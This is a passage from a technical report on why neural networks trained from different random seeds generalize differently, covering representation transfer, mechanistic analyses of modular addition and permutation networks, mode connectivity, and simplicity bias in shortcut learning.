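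Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two regions. A model with one coherent map of the world should be able to answer them, but a model that handles each region separately may not.

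The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park treat only scores above 0.205 as generalization, which is just above the best result from models whose pretraining text never related the two regions. By that standard, 216 models failed, 47 generalized weakly, and 15 generalized well, scoring at least 0.30. Most models, including many that failed on the mixed questions, did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

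Differences in loss within the 5% band explain little of this variation. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 good ones, about as many as a random selection would. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same held-out loss. The resulting models' accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in generalization. McCoy and colleagues had found large differences among fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained model, so how much each stage matters probably depends on the task.

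### Copying representations and copying outputs

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in their representations, the internal activity that encodes each city. To check this, they first supplied the true coordinates to models at almost every layer, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry rather than from a distinct marker for each city.

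They then tried to transfer a representation from one of the best runs to a poor one. The method adds a penalty to the poor run's training loss:

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here x is a piece of text, θ and θ_teacher are the weights of the two models, and h₅ is the activity after the fifth of six layers. The penalty is zero when the two models' activity at that layer is identical. Yang and Park first applied it while training the poor run on ordinary pretraining text, which contained no examples of the new task, and kept applying it during fine-tuning.

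For comparison, they trained the same poor runs to match the probabilities the good run gave to each possible next character on the same text. The table shows the resulting accuracy on mixed questions for two poor runs.

| What the poor run copied | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Outputs, with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Internal representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

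The poor runs did learn to match the good run's outputs more closely, with the average divergence between their probabilities falling by more than half in one case and by more than three quarters in the other. But the outputs had been similar from the start, because both models had already learned to predict that text. Many internal maps can produce nearly the same outputs on familiar text, so the poor run could match those outputs without learning the better map. The original training data had posed the same problem. Outputs on mixed-region questions would presumably have been more informative, but copying them would have amounted to training on the test task.

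Yang and Park also copied the representation from each of 274 runs into the same poor run. When fine-tuning could change the representation only slowly, the poor run tended to improve more if the source run generalized better (r = 0.70). This is good evidence that representations cause some of the differences between runs. The transfer was only partial, though, since 0.28 is well below the 0.90 that models reached with the true coordinates.

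Yang and Park did not find out which property of a representation makes it good. Simple measures of its geometry hardly predicted generalization. A better predictor was how easily a linear formula could compute the answer to the new task from the model's activity before fine-tuning. Still, the top 27 models on this measure included only seven of the 15 good ones.

Under ordinary fine-tuning, models that generalized poorly still learned the training questions, largely by changing their representations. When a penalty slowed these changes, many of these models could no longer learn the training questions. In-distribution accuracy then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with generalization rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

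Yang and Park repeated the transfer in Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on ordinary text, using ten public runs with different seeds at each of two sizes. They fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The models learned which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. Yang and Park also trained them to name the country for 240 of the 400 people, then tested them on the other 160.

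Among models with 160 million parameters, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the pretraining seeds. Copying a stronger run's representation near the end of the network raised the worst run's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while holding that run close to its own original representation raised it only to 0.26. Copying from an early layer gave no additional benefit. Among models with 410 million parameters, copying from late layers raised two weak runs, from 0.28 and 0.37, to about 0.5 each. Copying outputs again had little effect, even though the models came to predict the same next token (word or word piece) 92–96% of the time.

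The Pythia runs are a less clean example of equally good models. *PolyPythias* (2025), which presents the extra seeds, reports that benchmark accuracy was generally consistent between them. However, two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers whose loss had spiked during training, so some of the variation at that size may come from training problems rather than from runs reaching different but equally good solutions.

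### Which arbitrary choices matter

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. Apicella and colleagues varied these choices separately in the earlier comparison of starting weights and data order, and found that a larger set of near-optimal models did not necessarily contain more disagreement.

Differences in accuracy between the individual networks help explain the sizes of the sets. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually produced the widest range of accuracies, so fewer networks were close enough to the best one to count as near-optimal. Changing dropout had much the same effect as changing data order. When Apicella and colleagues varied starting weights, data order and dropout together, the results were similar to those for starting weights alone.

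The sources differed less on images, and the dataset mattered more. The average network was about 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, yet at least two near-optimal networks gave different labels for as many as half of the test images. That share was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Apicella and colleagues used one architecture for tables and another for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the architecture caused the difference between the table and image results.

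Variation between seeds does not always come mainly from the starting weights. In the speech experiment, every run started from identical weights, and 78% of the seed variation in the main fairness measure remained after dropout was switched off. Ginjala and colleagues think data order probably explains most of what remained, although they did not control small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations.

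The effect of the seed cannot always be divided between starting weights and data order. Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained a model with every combination. Starting weights that had done well with their original data order did no better than others when paired with a new one, and the same was true of data orders paired with new starting weights. Two of the 90 new combinations generalized well, and both did better than either of the seeds they came from. Each combination had only one pretraining run, but the results suggest that a developer could not get a good model just by reusing successful starting weights.

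### Whether larger models agree more

Larger language models might become more alike because they fit the training text better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds at each size. They measured how far apart two models' predictions for the next token were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

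KL = Σ p(s) log [ p(s) / q(s) ]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The sum covers all possible tokens and equals zero when the two models make the same prediction.

At first the models were similar because they all gave every token nearly the same probability. They grew more similar until about step 256 of training, as they learned how common each token was. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the surrounding text, and their predictions diverged sharply. After that they slowly converged again. Their average prediction error fell throughout, even while their predictions were diverging.

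The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged, and finished about as far apart as they had started. The models' predictions converged for common words and for function words such as "the", but for rare words they ended up further apart than before training.

We would expect better models to agree on text like their training data, because two models that both predicted the true probabilities would match each other, just as two classifiers that make no errors on a dataset can't disagree on it. They could still disagree on text unlike the training data. Fehlauer and colleagues measured agreement on held-out text from the training source and on a grammar test, so their results do not show that larger models share a strategy elsewhere.

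Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether larger models vary less across seeds. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter speech model and found a gap of 2.66 points on Common Voice, compared with 8.57 for the smaller model. They used three seeds instead of six, but that would typically reduce the gap by only about a third, so the larger model probably did vary less. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a larger image model pretrained on far more photographs. The larger model's accuracy varied less across seeds on pixelated images, but its standard deviation on images with altered contrast was 1.9 points, more than twice ResNet-50's. In the BERT experiment with 1,000 runs per size, the larger model varied more.

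Results are also mixed for language models with over a billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when every run used the same data order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two ways of training a three-billion-parameter model, using three seeds for each. The difference between the two methods had the same direction for all three seeds in every category of ordinary benchmark, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

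Comparing model sizes using one run per size can also be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on longer sums than those in their training data. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. The ability could therefore appear to improve gradually or emerge suddenly with size, depending on which seed was used at each size.

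More data does not reliably reduce the variation between seeds either. In the speech experiment, going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings increased this variation. Going from 460 to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, made it less important on most measures. Variety may matter more than quantity, but Ginjala and colleagues could not confidently separate their effects.

### When every seed agrees

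Agreement between runs is harder to interpret than disagreement, because retraining samples only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator for this reason.

Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models, or 5.4%, generalized well. At that rate, someone who trained five models would have a 76% chance of finding none that generalized well, and could easily conclude that the architecture or the data made the task impossible. They would need 42 runs for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

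Even a large number of runs can all rely on the same proxy. HANS includes passive sentences, such as one saying that some senators were helped by a manager, paired with the false conclusion that the senators helped the manager. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models scored 4% or less on these pairs. A researcher who looked only at how much the scores varied would have found the models consistent, although nearly all of their answers were wrong. To detect a shared proxy, the researcher needs to know the right answers on inputs where it fails, which means specifying part of the intended behavior in the stress test.

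## Reverse-engineering networks that solve the same task

Comparing outputs can show that two networks disagree, but not how either one computes its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's weights compute, often work on small networks trained on mathematical tasks. These tasks have few enough possible inputs that researchers can check them all, and two networks that get every one right can differ only internally.

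### The clock and the pizza

The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 pairs to add. They closely examined two networks, one of which had ordinary attention, the mechanism that controls how much information each position in a transformer takes from the others. In the other network, they fixed attention at a constant value, so that attention could only add the information from the two inputs together.

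Both networks learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. On each circle, the number a sits at

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. Each network used several circles with different values of k.

The network with ordinary attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network:

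1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The network with constant attention could not multiply its inputs in this way, and it used a different method, the pizza algorithm:

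1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the point halfway between them, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the angle of that point and score each c, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c).

This works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15°, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 3, though it is closer to the center. The midpoint of 9 and 4 is at 195°, on the same line but on the other side of the center. Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. The lines for different sums divide the circle into slices, hence the name. A network can approximate this doubling using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

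The extra factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is the algorithm's weak point. When two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the center, whatever their sum. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite the factor is only about 0.027, so the right answer barely outscores the others. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

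### Telling two perfect networks apart

Zhong and colleagues could not tell the networks apart by their answers, so they looked at the scores that determine those answers. They first measured whether small changes to the two input vectors affect a score in the same way. In the pizza algorithm they should, because the network adds the vectors first. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the typical variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends heavily on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

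They also intervened on the networks by removing all but a few of the circles.

| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of response to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the six main dimensions (three circles) kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular values of a − b. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is strong evidence because the formulas predict where each damaged network should fail.

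The formulas alone gave less decisive evidence. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, but the clock formula explained about 75%, so someone who had tested only the clock formula might have accepted it.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had cleanly circular representations, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. The clock and the pizza are therefore the two best-understood methods, and there may be many more.

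### One algorithm or two

Two later papers argue that the clock and pizza networks have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, so the networks use an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on it, and only the correct answer is in every circle's set.

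This account predicts that the number of different circle spacings a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. They compare the shared procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, so the low-level circuits can still differ.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the two kinds of network learn different circuits. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the inputs to the first hidden layer after attention. If the clock network had already added the angles, these inputs should trace a circle, but they filled a flat disc, as in the pizza network. The team then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pairs of numbers activated each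 hidden unit most. The two attention types were 0.03 apart on their distance measure, while each was at least 0.17 from a design that kept the two inputs separate.

In the same paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed Zhong and colleagues' first measure and found that the two attention types still differed strongly on average, although the ranges overlapped and the measure could not classify every network. They also found that a few units in the networks with ordinary attention did respond to the sum of the angles, as the clock algorithm requires.

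The networks seem to share a general plan and much of their first-layer geometry, so the original view that they use two entirely separate algorithms now looks too strong. But they still differ in some way that the shared geometry does not explain, because removing circles creates blind spots in one network and not in the other.

### The dispute over permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives a third. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 59 is another example. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the combined rearrangement ab from a and b. They proposed that the networks work as follows:

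1. Convert a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. This is highest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the clock is a special case. A group has several basic sets of matrices that a network could use. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, scores calculated from two of these sets explained 84.8% of the variance in the real scores. Networks trained from different seeds used different sets. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but differ arbitrarily in the details, which they call weak universality.

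Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are 1 and −1. They think the networks sort permutations into cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as sending 1 to 5. In one of their examples, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a hidden unit, and the two values cancel exactly when the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. Together, units that test all 25 conditions of this kind can identify any permutation of five objects.

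Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and tested their account with interventions. If the networks rely on cancellation, reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden units should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should sharply reduce it. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They also replaced the network's activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. This reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict. They could also explain why the matrix formula fitted the scores so well. The number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the traces.

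Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two earlier accounts each described part of the same structure. For example, each permutation of four objects corresponds to a matrix that rearranges the corners of a tetrahedron centered at the origin. A unit that uses these matrices to track one corner has the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed, because its values come from a single set of matrices. It also has the property Stander and colleagues noticed, because it gives the same value for all permutations that send that corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues also proved that any single function with both properties must have this form.

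They also tested the explanations more strictly, by checking whether each could help prove that a network is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a program that builds an idealized network from an explanation, checks its answers, and calculates how far the real network could deviate from it. They ran it on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. With the coset explanation, the program couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. With their own explanation, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input.

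For roughly half of the networks, Wu and colleagues' explanation also provided no guarantee. Many of these networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, with some lacking part of the required set of units. Networks trained in the same way on the same task therefore did differ, but not along the lines of the two rival explanations, because all of the networks had both of the properties that the earlier researchers had described.

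Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and they got broadly similar results. An intervention result that matches an explanation's prediction is therefore weak evidence for that explanation when other explanations predict the same result.

### Paths between trained networks

Nobody can reverse-engineer a large network completely, so some researchers use a cruder comparison. They treat two trained networks as points in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight, and measure the loss along a path between them. If some path keeps the loss low throughout, the networks are mode connected. The simplest path is a straight line, which blends the two sets of weights in changing proportions. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier along this line:

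barrier = max L((1−λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

Here A and B are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and λ runs from 0 to 1. If the endpoints have losses of 0.10 and 0.12 and the loss peaks at 0.50 between them, the barrier is 0.39.

Simple curved paths through parameter space often connect separately trained networks while keeping the training loss close to zero. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts that researchers expected high loss barriers in every direction before they found these paths. The networks along such a path are different functions and can disagree on test inputs, so two connected networks are not necessarily equivalent.

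Straight paths may be more informative. Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned text classifiers on three language tasks and measured the loss along straight lines between their weights. The classifiers fell into clusters, with low loss along the lines within a cluster and large barriers between clusters. On the sentence-implication task that McCoy and colleagues used, two clusters relied on different proxies for understanding the sentences. One behaved on unfamiliar text as if word order did not matter, and the other used rough rules about syntax.

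In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found curved paths of low loss, but no straight ones, between networks that relied on different features. They conjecture that two networks with no straight low-loss path between them, even after allowing for symmetries, must rely on different mechanisms. Fine-tuned networks that no longer had a straight low-loss path to the original network also behaved differently from it on inputs with altered features.

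The condition about symmetries is important because there can be a barrier between two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its input weights are 1 and −1. Listing the units in the opposite order gives weights of −1 and 1 and the same function. But halfway between the two networks, both input weights are 0, so the output is always 0.

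Much of the later work has tried to remove such barriers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that low-loss straight paths typically require either a shared early stage of training or a procedure that lines up the units first. Reordering units is not enough for transformers, so Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed a wider range of changes that leave a network's function intact. They found straight paths with low or no barriers between independently trained image models, and between independently trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that adjusting both networks instead of one lowers the barriers further.

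A barrier between networks trained from scratch is thus poor evidence that they use different strategies. Even after alignment, the measured barrier is only an upper limit, because a better alignment might lower it. This objection applies less to Juneja and colleagues' result, because fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model start with their units in the same order, and the clusters also differed on diagnostic tests. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) accepts both 2022 findings and adds theoretical cases in which straight paths fail, but it does not independently replicate the findings. A barrier is best used to suggest which networks to compare on new inputs.

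### The same job in different layers

Networks can also differ in where they carry out a computation. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) studied how Pythia language models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", where "marinated" shows that the lamb is food. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, and each can draw information from different earlier words. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

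Across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters), the head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. But the largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training.

It is less certain that the heads in all nine seeds do the same job. Rivière and Trott disabled two such heads in layer 3 of the model's main release, which made the model worse at separating meanings, but they did not do this for the nine seeds. They also found that similar attention patterns can be misleading. When they changed phrases like "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other mostly attended to "of". The second head had largely been attending to the previous word, which the original phrases could not reveal because "friendly" came directly before "lamb".

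A difference in layer alone is weak evidence of how a model will generalize. But it matters when reusing an intervention, since disabling a head in layer 3 could miss its counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in more similar ways. The researchers compare two networks by finding the items that each one represents as most similar to a given item, then measuring how much the two lists overlap. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also matched image models more closely, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from pictures.

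One of their explanations is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one. In this report's terms, each additional task removes members from the Rashomon set. If so, the variety among small models trained on a single task could be a poor guide to the variety among large general-purpose ones. The work on modular addition and on aligned transformers also suggests less variety, because networks that had looked different shared more structure once researchers compared them in a suitable way.

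But the measured similarity between language and image models was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues leave open how to interpret that number. More importantly, two networks can organize their inputs similarly and still use the information differently. Both might represent an animal's shape and its background, but the final layer of one might rely on the shape while the other's relies on the background. Convergent representations would make the intended strategy available to more networks, but would not ensure that they use it.

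### When two strategies count as different

All of these comparisons assume that a network has one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of one network could each reproduce its behavior, a single part could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the usual causal tests. If incompatible explanations can fit a single network, finding different explanations for two networks does not show that the networks differ. In the dispute over permutations, for example, the rival accounts described the same kind of network.

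The question is easier to answer if it is about behavior. On the evidence so far, a reasonable criterion is that two strategies differ in a way that matters when the networks respond differently to some input or intervention. Two explanations that make the same predictions for every possible test can count as one strategy, so no one has to find the one true explanation.

An intervention has to identify a component by what it does rather than by its position. "Switch off the first hidden unit" would wrongly count the two versions of the absolute-value network as different. "Switch off the unit that responds to positive numbers" has the same effect on both versions, so they count as the same. By the same standard, a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 4 can be part of the same strategy if disabling either one has the same effect.

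Juneja and colleagues' clusters meet the criterion in the way that matters most for intended generalization, because models from different clusters behave differently on ordinary sentences. The clock and pizza networks give the same answer for every pair of numbers, and meet the criterion only through interventions, such as removing circles, that make their answers differ. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues treated one layer of the pizza network as a black box and checked only its output. That gap does not undermine the distinction under this criterion, because the networks failed differently when circles were removed, whatever happens inside that layer.

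The criterion can show that two networks differ more easily than it can show that they are the same, because another test could always distinguish networks that every earlier test failed to separate. It also gives a reason to care about internal differences that no input exposes. Fine-tuning, pruning and suppression change the network itself, and two networks that gave identical answers before such a change may respond to it differently.

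## Which of the fitting models training tends to find

The share of fitting models that use the intended strategy can differ greatly from the chance that training produces such a model. Almost none of the billion rules that fit the five-feature data just copy one feature, yet the networks in a similar experiment by Scimeca and colleagues mostly copied color.

Part of the reason is that many more settings of a network's weights compute some functions than others. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write P(f) for the chance that a network with random weights computes the function f. If someone keeps drawing random weights until the network fits the training data S, the chance of ending up with a particular fitting function f is

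P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose a random network has a 2% chance of copying color, a 0.1% chance of copying shape, and a one-in-a-billion chance of computing each of a million other fitting rules. The total is 2.2%, so this procedure returns color 91% of the time and shape 4.5% of the time. Shape does far better than its one-in-a-million share of the rules, but color still wins.

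In real training, the resulting model also depends on which features reduce the loss fastest, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples.

### How an easy feature crowds out the others

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could state exactly how simple each feature was. They call a feature simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the labels. For their simplest feature, positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, so one piece is enough. For a more complex feature, positive and negative examples alternate across five regions, so the boundary needs four pieces.

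Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest one. When that feature's values were shuffled among the examples, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all the complex features changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn to use the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

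The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples from the same source. If we measure loss on new examples and set a tolerance of three percentage points, these networks are outside the Rashomon set. The same networks could represent better models, but training did not find them, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

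Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer prefers the simple feature in a simplified version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines this bias more rigorously and shows that such networks have it. It is less clear how far the result extends to natural data, where nobody can count the pieces each feature needs. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple in this sense.

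*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes a mechanism for this crowding out. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two labels is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the network's score in favor of the correct label. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once an easy feature has raised an example's margin to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to learning other features.

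The paper demonstrates this with two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift allowed a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and standard regularization did not restore the curved boundary. Penalizing large output scores did, which fits the explanation because the penalty stops the easy feature from driving the margins so high.

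For a simplified network with two interacting features, *Gradient Starvation* also proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces how much the network responds to the weaker one even after training, so the effect is more than a delay in learning. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features starving rarer ones. Starvation can also help, because a network that has learned the intended feature quickly is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

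### Why a large margin can favor the shortcut

In many datasets, the shortcut is wrong for a few training examples while the core feature is right for all of them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on such data need not end up with the core feature, even though the exceptions keep a high loss until the network gets them right.

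In one experiment, researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature, the core feature, was always 1 or −1, matching the label. Another, the shortcut, was 10 or −10, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 features were random noise. The classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40%, although the core feature alone would have given 100%.

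When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss leads toward the maximum-margin solution. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect.

A model that relies on the shortcut can fit the exceptions and still have smaller weights than one that uses the core feature. Suppose the shortcut is wrong for only one training example, a photograph with label 1 that also has a scratch found nowhere else. A third feature has the value 10 for that photograph and 0 for the rest. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut and 0.2 on the scratch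 gives the same margins, with a sum of only 0.05.

The exact maximum-margin solution is close to the second option. On an ordinary training example, the shortcut contributes 0.95 to the margin and the core feature 0.05. The classifier has memorized the exception by its scratch, which doesn't help with a new photograph where the shortcut is wrong. If there were more exceptions, each with its own scratch, memorizing them would take more weight. The shortcut would still outweigh the core feature until there were 25 exceptions.

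Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their setup. The model gives the shortcut more weight than the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, exceptions to it are rare enough, and there are enough noise features for the model to memorize those exceptions. This can happen even with fewer features than training examples, so the model doesn't have to be oversized.

They also prove that a preference for equal margins would select a different model. In their setup, with fewer features than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses the core feature alone. Loss functions that discourage margins from growing past a threshold reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

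This account can be consistent with Shah and colleagues' results, in which networks had small margins even though a larger-margin boundary would have used every feature. They measure a margin as the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, maximizing that distance is equivalent to keeping the weights small for a given score. In a network with hidden layers, keeping the weights small may not maximize the distance, because a simple feature may give high scores with small weights even though the boundary passes close to the data.

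Retraining with new seeds may not remove these biases. Shah and colleagues found that even ensembles of independently trained networks did not use the complex features.

### Measuring preference by volume

Researchers have also studied how much of the preference for some functions comes from the network's architecture alone. The volume hypothesis holds that networks generalize well mainly because good solutions occupy much more of weight space than bad ones. If so, any method that finds a fitting network will probably find a good one.

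*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with guess-and-check, a method that draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD. The method is impractical for larger sets because random weights would too rarely fit every example, much as random guesses would match 32 two-way labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

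*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the close match between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. These were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fit the data, and learning practically stopped. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guess-and-check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images and SGD averaged 83.6%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Wider networks also improved SGD's results but not those of guess-and-check, so some of the benefit of width comes from the training method.

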